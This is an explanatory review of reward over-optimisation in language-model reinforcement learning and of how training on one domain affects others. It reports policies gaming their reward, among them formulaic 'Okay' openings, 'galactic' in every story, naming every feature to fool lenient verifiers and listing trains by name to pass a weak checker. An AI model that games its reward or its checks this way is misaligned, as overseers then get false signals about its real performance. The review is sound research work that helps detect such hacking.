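Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. This reward is β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt, where β is again the penalty weight. Any policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO adjusts the policy to make its implied reward higher for the preferred output in each pair than for the rejected one.

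Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is prone to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, and varied the penalty weight. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the largest models often did best after a quarter of the first epoch. Their decline therefore began before they had seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated data could not have caused it.

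The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for either formula.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest did so much less, and hardly at all with IPO. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models resisted over-optimisation in the earlier experiments. This may explain why policy size mattered here but had only a weak effect there.

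Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, which the starting model considers equally likely. One annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is lowest whenever the two are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and gives C, which no annotator saw, the remaining 99%. This is hard to notice from the usual training statistics, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward had a clear relationship with the win rate.

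### Rubrics and reward models for open-ended work

The same pattern appears when a language model grades answers against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o mini as the training grader and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold grader. Every 20 steps, both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 medical prompts from a separate benchmark whose rubrics were written by physicians. The gold grader's medical score fell after about step 240, while the training grader's score kept rising. On science prompts, the gold grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

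The proposed remedy is to leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. A policy may have learned to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary because this satisfies "well organised" on every prompt. Under this scheme, the trick pays only at the steps that include that criterion. All rollouts for the same prompt face the same criteria, since otherwise one could get a higher reward merely because its criteria were easier. With 8-billion-parameter models, the average gold scores over steps 400 to 600 were:

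| Criteria left out | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The best scores during each run differed much less, so the remedy mainly slowed the decline. With half the criteria left out, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The advantage lasted when the runs continued to two full epochs. The medical gains are small, though, and leaving out half the criteria did not help a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Leaving out 60% was slightly worse than using the full rubric.

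Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing, which makes omitting criteria at random less effective. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are absent at only 12.5% of steps. If they are instead omitted together as one block, this rises to 50%. Omitting similar criteria in blocks did better than omitting each criterion independently, in both domains and at all three model sizes. A method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the rollouts scored 27.0% on the medical domain late in training, which was lower than the unmodified rubric. Those criteria may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

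A developer can also penalise undesirable behaviour as it appears. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing, each with a reward model learned from human preferences. They compared ordinary training with a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 rollouts and their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and can write a penalty for one of them. Another model checks every rollout against the current penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts trigger it any longer.

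| | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Writing, best | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The scores in the table come from separate benchmarks. The score given by the reward model kept rising in ordinary training and ended higher than with Dynalize.

The problem is easy to see in the outputs. In ordinary training, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum that the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

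One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect that most of them begin this way. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained on conversations in which the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that marked the known bad habits as worse to the original set of about 30,000. A new policy trained against the repaired model exploited it too, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on its test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a developer would have learned little from it about what would happen in training. The result makes a one-off repair look inadequate, but it does not test the prediction about repeated rounds of fresh human data, because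 this was a single repair with comparisons built from old rollouts.

### Verifiers with known flaws

With graders and reward models, nobody knows exactly how far the training reward is from the true goal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a small artificial task in which the true reward can be calculated. A list of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must give the decision and name the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each case. The true reward combines precision (the share of named features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that the model names).

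The experiment trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against verifiers with seven kinds of flaw. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True reward at step 150 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated list of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses certain similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
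| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |

A policy can exploit the last two verifiers by naming nearly every feature. By the end of one run, the policy's explanations named eight features when three would have been enough to determine the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision gave no learning signal at most steps, because nearly every rollout got the decision right.

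The verifier with outdated rules did little or no harm, even though its scores were more than 0.3 too low on average by the end. Subtracting a constant from every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so training depends mostly on whether the verifier ranks the rollouts correctly. The verifier that confused similar features was also nearly harmless, though one of its two runs lost slightly more than the experiment's definition of harmless allowed.

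A developer can check a verifier for ordering errors before training. In the experiment, each verifier scored pairs of prepared explanations, and its error rate was the share of pairs in which it scored the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that checked whether the features were enough, and 3% to 5% for those that confused similar features. At the same error rate, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did more than twice as much damage as those that scored them too harshly, because the policy can exploit generous errors, while harsh ones mostly waste good rollouts.

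The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. In ten further runs with other software, settings and models, the verifier that checked whether the features were enough always lowered the true reward relative to exact training. The drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and in three runs it was within two standard errors of zero. Several attempts to explain the difference failed. The experiment did not test any model above 4 billion parameters.

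### Wrong answers in the training set

Even a perfect checking program gives the wrong reward if its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset of supposedly 100% incorrect maths answers with stronger models and by hand. About 16% of the answers were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had marked an equivalent format as wrong. Training on this dataset had come within 5% of training on correct answers in a widely discussed experiment, one of the results that had suggested wrong answer keys hardly matter.

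Researchers removed the problems whose supposedly wrong answers were actually right, then trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the remaining 12,769. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of maths tests than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box. This suggests that the apparent benefit of training on wrong answers came partly from the right ones among them and partly from learning the format.

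The training reward, however, was on average 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the right ones. The wrong answers came from the same base model's mistakes, so the policy already tended to produce them and could easily learn to do so more often. The policy trained on them had a slightly higher pass@1 than the base model, but with several attempts per problem its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower than the base model's.

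Real datasets usually contain both correct and incorrect answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, performance fell by about 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers. At 50%, none of five alternative algorithms recovered the loss, including one designed for noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang also found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. They tested both versions on a separately corrected test set, so the original errors could not have favoured either one.

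These results are partly compatible with the view that training can tolerate some random verifier error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites a finding that up to 15% random noise is mostly harmless when the reward depends only on the final answer. In the paper's own experiment, a 15% error rate for each of ten features affects about 80% of rollouts, so similar percentages can mean very different amounts of noise. A wrong answer key also rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up, so the error is not random across rollouts.

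### A shortcut that appears halfway through a run

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, show that a flaw in the verifier can have no visible effect for hundreds of training steps. In their tasks, the model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a rule that explains the difference. A correct rule might be that trains with a red car go east. But a verifier that tests the answer only on those trains will also accept a useless answer that lists every eastbound train by name.

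A stricter verifier renames the trains and tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that lists trains by name fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B, an openly published model, for about 500 steps each, differing only in the verifier. They measured the reward from both verifiers in each run.

In the run with the weak verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's reward then kept rising while the stricter verifier's reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The policy had stopped getting better at finding rules, though it had not become clearly worse. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The comparison uses only one run of each kind, but the difference is so large that the change of verifier is a convincing explanation.

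Helff and colleagues also looked for the same shortcut in released models. Olmo 3 32B never used it in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a longer reinforcement-learning run with the same setup, used it in 13. That is consistent with models finding more shortcuts when trained for longer, but 13 is a small number. Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the models they tested without RLVR showed it. However, two of the Olmo models trained with RLVR did not show it either, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI had trained its models. The two controlled runs are much better evidence of the cause.

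### How far to trust the second score

The strongest of these experiments change only the reward and keep the starting model, prompts and algorithm the same. If the results then differ, the likely cause is a flawed reward rather than memorisation or forgetting. Their main weakness is that they usually measure the true goal with another model or a benchmark.

The gold model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues was trained on human preferences and has errors of its own. Their curves show how far the small reward models diverged from the gold model, but not how far the gold model diverged from what people wanted. The small models had the same architecture and learned from the gold model's choices, so they may have learned some of its mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so people might notice the policy getting worse before the gold score falls.

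A gold grader can also exaggerate a decline if its bias depends on style. A grader that penalizes formulaic answers more than readers would could give lower and lower scores as the policy became more formulaic. A constant bias would shift the grader's whole curve without changing its shape, so it cannot explain why the gold score falls while the training reward rises. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its grader may have a style bias. However, the remedy helped most on criteria about substance, such as clinical accuracy and comparisons between findings, which makes style bias less likely to explain the whole decline.

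Using several graders reduces dependence on any one of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three strong models from different families. It also separates two problems that can be confused when there is only one gold grader. The training grader may give credit for criteria that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse overall because the rubric leaves something out. A stronger grader that uses the same rubric will catch only the first.

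In the Dynalize experiments, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so the penalties might have trained the policy to give responses that GLM 5.2 in particular scores highly. Baldo and colleagues repeated the grading with Kimi K3, which gave ordinary training 3.54 at step 200 and Dynalize 4.06, so the advantage does not seem to depend on a single grader.

Exact measures also have problems, because they exist only for narrow tasks and an average can still hide the flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested its trained models on access rules from real software. The model that had learned to name nearly everything got the highest overall score, because its near-perfect recall outweighed its precision, which was tied for the lowest. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have picked that model.

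### When verifiers postpone the turn

In the runs with an exact or sufficiently strict verifier, the true reward kept rising as long as the training reward did. These runs lasted only 150 to 500 steps, but longer runs with an exact verifier should show the same pattern, because such a verifier makes the two rewards identical on the trained task.

When a verifier is flawed, the timing of overfitting depends on when the policy samples outputs that exploit the flaw, because training can reinforce only sampled outputs. The weak train verifier would have accepted a list of names from the first step, but the effect became visible only around step 250. A developer who stopped at step 200 could have concluded that the verifier was safe.

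Models seem to take shortcuts more often on harder problems. Across the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 of 498 shortcuts were in the harder half of the tasks. Giving one model more time to reason also raised the number of shortcuts it took, from 0 to 32 and then to 84. Over a long run, a policy may solve most of the easy problems properly, which would leave the hard ones as the main source of further reward.

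Making a verifier stricter can cause it to reject correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that rule-based maths checkers do this when answers are in unfamiliar formats, and that policies can exploit model-based checkers. Because accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones, a checker that is sometimes too strict is probably the safer choice, provided that it still accepts enough correct answers for the policy to learn.

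Developers can find some flaws in a verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier with deliberately wrong outputs. For example, a code verifier that runs only the tests visible to the model can reward a program that fails on everything else. Testing the verifier takes fewer resources than discovering the problem from a trained policy, but it can only find tricks that the tester thinks of or an automatic search generates.

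A model trained with a verifier can get worse at tasks the verifier cannot check. AIML-TUDA, a machine-learning laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, continued training Olmo 3 7B Think for 1,850 steps with the same recipe and data. The model's average score on instruction following rose by 6.6 points, while its score on open-ended chat fell by 10.5 points.

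## Training in one domain and testing in others

To find out what a run has changed outside the domain it trained on, researchers test the model on other domains before and after. Suppose a model starts a maths run with a score of 50% on a set of law questions. Its later scores could follow any of these patterns:

| Outcome | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
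| Negative transfer | 50 | 47 | 44 |
| Transfer that shrinks with more steps | 50 | 56 | 52 |

In the last case, a developer who tested only the final model would find a gain of two points and would not know that it had been six points at step 500. Only testing checkpoints during the run can reveal this decline, and most studies report scores only from before and after training.

### Eighteen released models

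Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 openly released reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with the models their developers had started from. They chose the 18 from a public model library, keeping only models whose developers had disclosed the training data. They tested each model on 16 benchmarks: four in maths, seven in code and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. They counted a benchmark as in-domain if the model's training data included that domain.

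On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points in the domain they had trained on (median +1.7) and lost 3.19 points out-of-domain (median −2.5). The changes varied widely, from −26.0 to +30.1 points in-domain and from −27.9 to +24.3 out-of-domain. Twelve models got worse out-of-domain, but eight also got worse in-domain.

Some of the largest changes in score probably have little to do with reasoning. Skywork-o1-Open fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a table is true. Guessing would get about half of these right, so the drop suggests that the model stopped giving its answer in a form the scoring program could read. In the other direction, the starting model for Absolute Zero Reasoner Coder 7B solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and the trained model solved 76.8%. The starting model was built for coding and almost certainly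 knew some Python, so part of this gain probably also came from answer format.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions. They cite the same Absolute Zero model, which trained on problems it generated itself, as evidence that reinforcement learning fails to transfer even without a large training set. The model gained 30.1 points on code and lost 23.3 points elsewhere. However, it improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks, and its score on the school maths problems in GSM8K rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. The average is negative because its score on LegalBench, a very large collection of legal tasks, fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. With equal weights for each benchmark, the loss of 23.3 points would become a gain of 14.1.

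A comparison of released models also reflects everything else the developer changed between the two versions. One Llama-based model in the sample, which the study classifies as trained on instruction following, rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. Instruction-following data alone is unlikely to have caused that gain.

### One starting model, three training sets

To isolate the effect of the training domain, Hu and colleagues did their own training runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. They trained it separately on maths, code and knowledge questions, each time using GRPO on 40,000 problems for one epoch of 625 steps. They checked a sample of rewards by hand and found 94% to 99% correct, depending on the domain, so badly flawed rewards probably don't explain the results.

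The maths run gained 3.13 points on maths and lost 1.81 points on everything else. The code run also improved in its own domain and got worse outside it. The knowledge run had the largest rise in training reward, 71%, but lost about four points on the knowledge benchmarks and improved on maths.

Hu and colleagues attribute these results to how similar the reasoning is across domains. They argue that maths and code both proceed by strict logical steps, whereas legal and financial questions call for interpretation and outside knowledge. To test this, they had a strong language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and a second model label each step by type, such as planning, set-up or checking. They measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The difference was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge, and 0.69 between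 code and knowledge.

This fits the maths run's gains on code but does not explain the knowledge run well. The knowledge benchmarks differed from one another by only 0.19 on the same measure, about as much as maths differed from code, yet training on knowledge questions lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks more than training on maths or code did. "Knowledge" may be too broad a label. A model can learn to match short reference answers across many school subjects without getting better at reading a financial table.

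The maths run's loss of 1.81 points was also uneven across benchmarks. The model improved on eight of the twelve out-of-domain benchmarks, with gains of 3.7 points on HumanEval and 4.0 on MBPP, but lost 7.3 points on FinBench, a large set of financial problems. Weighting each benchmark equally gives an out-of-domain gain of about half a point.

### The maths run over 1,200 steps

Hu and colleagues also ran the maths training for two epochs and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, so these results can show how transfer changes during a run. The figures are changes from the starting model, in points.

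| Step | Maths | Other domains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 200 | +2.07 | −0.47 | 2.54 |
| 300 | +3.19 | −0.63 | 3.82 |
| 400 | +4.14 | −0.86 | 5.00 |
| 500 | +3.41 | −0.85 | 4.26 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
| 700 | +3.93 | −0.95 | 4.88 |
| 800 | +4.15 | −1.33 | 5.48 |
| 900 | +4.91 | −1.11 | 6.02 |
| 1,000 | +5.26 | −1.43 | 6.68 |
| 1,100 | +4.43 | −1.40 | 5.82 |
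| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model increasingly overfits to maths, and that the trend levels off after the first epoch. The gap grew by about four points between steps 100 and 1,200, but nearly three of those points came from the model getting better at maths. The maths benchmarks contain no training problems, so this improvement is not memorisation.

The gain in maths levelled off more clearly than the loss in other domains. During the second epoch, from step 600 to step 1,200, the maths gain grew by only 0.19 points, while the loss elsewhere grew by 0.55, almost as much as between steps 100 and 600. If that loss is real, the second epoch did more harm than good.

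The scores on individual benchmarks, which Hu and colleagues give for every half epoch, make it possible to see what lies behind the average. These are the nine out-of-domain benchmarks on which the starting model scored above 10%:

| Benchmark | Start | Half epoch | 1 epoch | 1½ epochs | 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
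| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 28.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 65.9 | 60.4 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 48.7 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 20.0 |

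FinBench is the only one of the twelve benchmarks where scores fell at every checkpoint, ending 5.1 points down. It probably accounts for most of the reported average loss of 1.47 points, because LegalBench and TabFact fell by a point or less and the two code benchmarks with large drops have relatively few questions. With equal weights, the average loss over all twelve benchmarks is about 0.5 points, and without FinBench it is less than 0.1.

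The fall on FinBench does not look specific to maths either. In the one-epoch experiments, the score fell to 44.7% after maths training, 47.2% after code and 41.4% after knowledge questions. The cause seems to be something all three runs had in common, such as a change in how the model lays out its answers. Comparing the model's FinBench answers from before and after training would help to settle this.

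The trend is also small compared with the differences between runs. After one epoch, the original maths run had lost 1.81 points out-of-domain and the longer run had lost 0.92. That difference is nearly as large as the decline between steps 100 and 1,200. The gap is wider on MATH-500, where the original run scored 87.1% and the longer one 72.6%. The longer run's MATH-500 score hardly changed after the first half epoch, and its GSM8K score stayed well above the starting model's. The MATH-500 gap therefore looks more like a difference in how the models were tested than a loss of skill. If so, comparisons with the starting model are less reliable on other benchmarks too.

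In this run, average performance in other domains was already below the starting level at step 100. The checkpoints therefore show slight negative transfer that got worse, mostly on one benchmark, rather than a general benefit that appeared and then shrank. The MedQA score rose and then partly fell back, but the fall was only about three points and comes from a single checkpoint.

A different starting model gave the opposite result out-of-domain. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same maths problems, it gained 6.47 points on maths and 1.41 points elsewhere. They treat this as confirmation because the gap between the two changes was about five points for both starting models. But gaining less elsewhere than on maths is not a loss of generality. Llama's average gain outside maths also combines large changes in opposite directions: MedQA rose from 20.1%, about the level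 of guessing, to 53.5%, while MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

### Gains from learning how to answer

Base models, which have had only pretraining, often improve on almost all tasks after reinforcement learning on almost any one of them. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 epochs on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The logic domain consisted of "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some speakers always lie and the others always tell the truth, and the puzzle domain mixed 36 other types. The table gives the change in accuracy between the first and last training steps.

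| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars raised maths accuracy almost as much as training on maths problems did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a great deal of maths in pretraining, and that any of the four datasets could activate it. Maths training also raised the model's score on GPQA, a science test, from about 10% to 19.6%. Guessing should score 25%, since each question has four options, so much of that gain must have come simply from answering in a readable form more often.

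*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much such learning can contribute. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for correct maths answers raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 71.0%. Rewarding only the format of its answers produced about half that gain, raising the score to 55.3%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, gained nothing from the format reward.

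The reverse can happen when the training format does not suit the test. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained base and instruction-tuned models on code, and found that this improved the instruction-tuned model's scores in other domains but lowered the base model's. The rigid layout of the code data seems to have made the base model format its answers to non-code questions inconsistently, so the scoring program often could not extract them. Its maths score would then fall even if its working was as good as before.

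If maths gains come partly from eliciting what a model already knows, they should not depend much on training with maths. Consistent with this, *Where and What to Reward?* found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved maths and code nearly as much as maths training with a verifier did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended, while training with a verifier soon stopped helping, whatever the prompts.

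### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models, including some trained by SFT and some by reinforcement learning. They measured transfer with an index:

index = average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on maths × 100

For example, a model that improves its maths scores by 50% and its other scores by 10% has an index of 20. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage, the index was negative for all nine SFT models listed. It was positive for five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning and −6.8 for the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B.

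That comparison is tilted in favour of reinforcement learning, because all six of the reinforcement-learning models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models that had already learned to follow instructions and so had more abilities to lose. Huan and colleagues therefore trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, once with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. The SFT version learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives averages over four benchmarks in each group.

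| Benchmarks | Start | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Here reinforcement learning on maths alone improved all three groups, while SFT more than halved the average on tasks that need little reasoning. Part of this drop again looks like a problem with how the SFT model answered. It scored 2.3% on a test of whether a text contains invented claims, where guessing should score far higher, and it tended to deliberate at length when asked to write a simple email. The SFT run also used a learning rate 50 times as high as the reinforcement-learning run, which could explain some of the difference in how far the two models moved from the starting model.

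The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 adds experiments and gives a narrower explanation. It attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from outputs it has just written. Supervised training on such outputs also transferred well, so the source of the training text matters more than whether the signal is a reward.

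The starting models were very different, which may explain why these results appear to contradict the losses in *Breaking Barriers*. Qwen3-14B-Base had never learned to answer in the expected way, and it scored only 10% on a conversational question-answering test before the run. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used had already been trained to imitate a strong reasoning model, so it had fewer easy gains left to offset any losses. The run by Huan and colleagues also lasted only 140 steps. It shows that a short maths run need not damage other skills, but it doesn't show what a run ten times as long would do.

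### Where maths training fails to help

Training may not transfer to other domains even when the starting model has room to improve. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, repeating each configuration three times. Accuracy on other maths benchmarks rose steadily with more training, but accuracy on code and science questions barely changed at any model size.

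Larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at Zebra puzzles as training went on. In these puzzles the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house from a list of clues. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive maths training may have interfered with the reasoning that the puzzles need. A less worrying possibility is that the models could still solve the puzzles but lost the habit of writing answers in the required format. The maths prompts asked for a final answer in a box, while the puzzle prompts asked for a whole table in a strict machine-readable format. The test had only 200 puzzles, but the scores drifted downwards over the run, which makes chance a less plausible explanation than it would be for a single low score.

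Studies disagree even about whether maths training helps with code. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that it often reduces coding performance, although it improves puzzle-solving. Some of the before-and-after scores from Huan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues show how much depends on the model and the test:

| Starting model | Code benchmark | Before | After maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
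| Qwen3-14B-Base | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HumanEval | 49.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MBPP | 56.1 | 39.5 |

The last two rows come from the same trained model. Its score rose on HumanEval but fell sharply on MBPP, so testing on only one of them would give a misleading picture of how the training transferred to code.

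Wu and colleagues studied transfer on a much smaller scale by training on a single logic puzzle for up to 300 steps. During training, they tracked accuracy on that puzzle, on new puzzles of the same type and on the other 34 types. If the starting model could solve the puzzle in even one of 16 attempts, it soon learned to solve it reliably. It also improved on new puzzles of the same type, so it had learned more than one answer, but it did not improve on the other types. The result was the same for a Qwen model and a Llama model.

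Training on a single maths problem can improve a model's performance on many others. The best-known result of this kind used Qwen models, and Wu and colleagues reproduced it. In their experiment, training on one selected problem raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 65.2%, compared with 71.0% after training on the full training set. The same method lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 32.5% to 30.3%, although the full training set raised it to 38.6%.

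Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the starting model can do the task, as measured by pass@k. Qwen could often solve the maths problems if it had several attempts, so a little training was enough to make those solutions more frequent. Neither model could solve many of the logic puzzles, and improving on them required a large training set. Training on the full set of puzzles raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%.

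Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the MATH500 test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a question, it could complete the rest word for word in 21% of cases. However, Wu and colleagues found similar gains on problems about newly invented mathematical operations, none of which Qwen could complete this way. Training on one example raised its score on these problems from 27.2% to 69.2%. Prior exposure may still inflate the MATH500 result, but this kind of transfer can occur without it.

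### Mixing domains as a remedy

If training on one domain can harm another, an obvious response is to train on both. Yang and colleagues compared training on the domains in sequence with mixing them in one run, and found that the order made a large difference. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on maths gradually lowered this to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. Training on maths first and science second gave 40.8%. The drop after maths training is stronger evidence of negative transfer than the small average losses in *Breaking Barriers*, because it is large and the model had just acquired the skill it lost.

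With three domains, the results were:

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The model trained on the worst sequence did badly even on logic, the last domain in its training, so earlier training can slow a model's learning of something new as well as cause it to forget. Mixing avoided both problems but lowered the maths score by about two points. In a second set of experiments, with puzzles in place of logic, mixing again had the highest average score, but its lead of 0.6 points over the best sequence and the separate models is too small to be conclusive from single runs. Mixing is also more practical because a developer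 does not have to know the right order in advance.

Mixing domains worked less well for Hu and colleagues. They drew 13,333 problems from each of their three training sets to match the total size of each single-domain run. Code improved by 1.91 points over the starting model, but maths fell by 3.62 and knowledge by 2.17. They report an overall improvement of 2.7 points over the single-domain models, but their table compares the mixed model with the worst single-domain model in each domain. Even then, the mixed model was 3.47 points behind on maths. Most of the maths loss came from MATH-500, where scores also dropped sharply in the long maths run, so the same doubt about testing applies. The smaller share of data for each domain may also have mattered.

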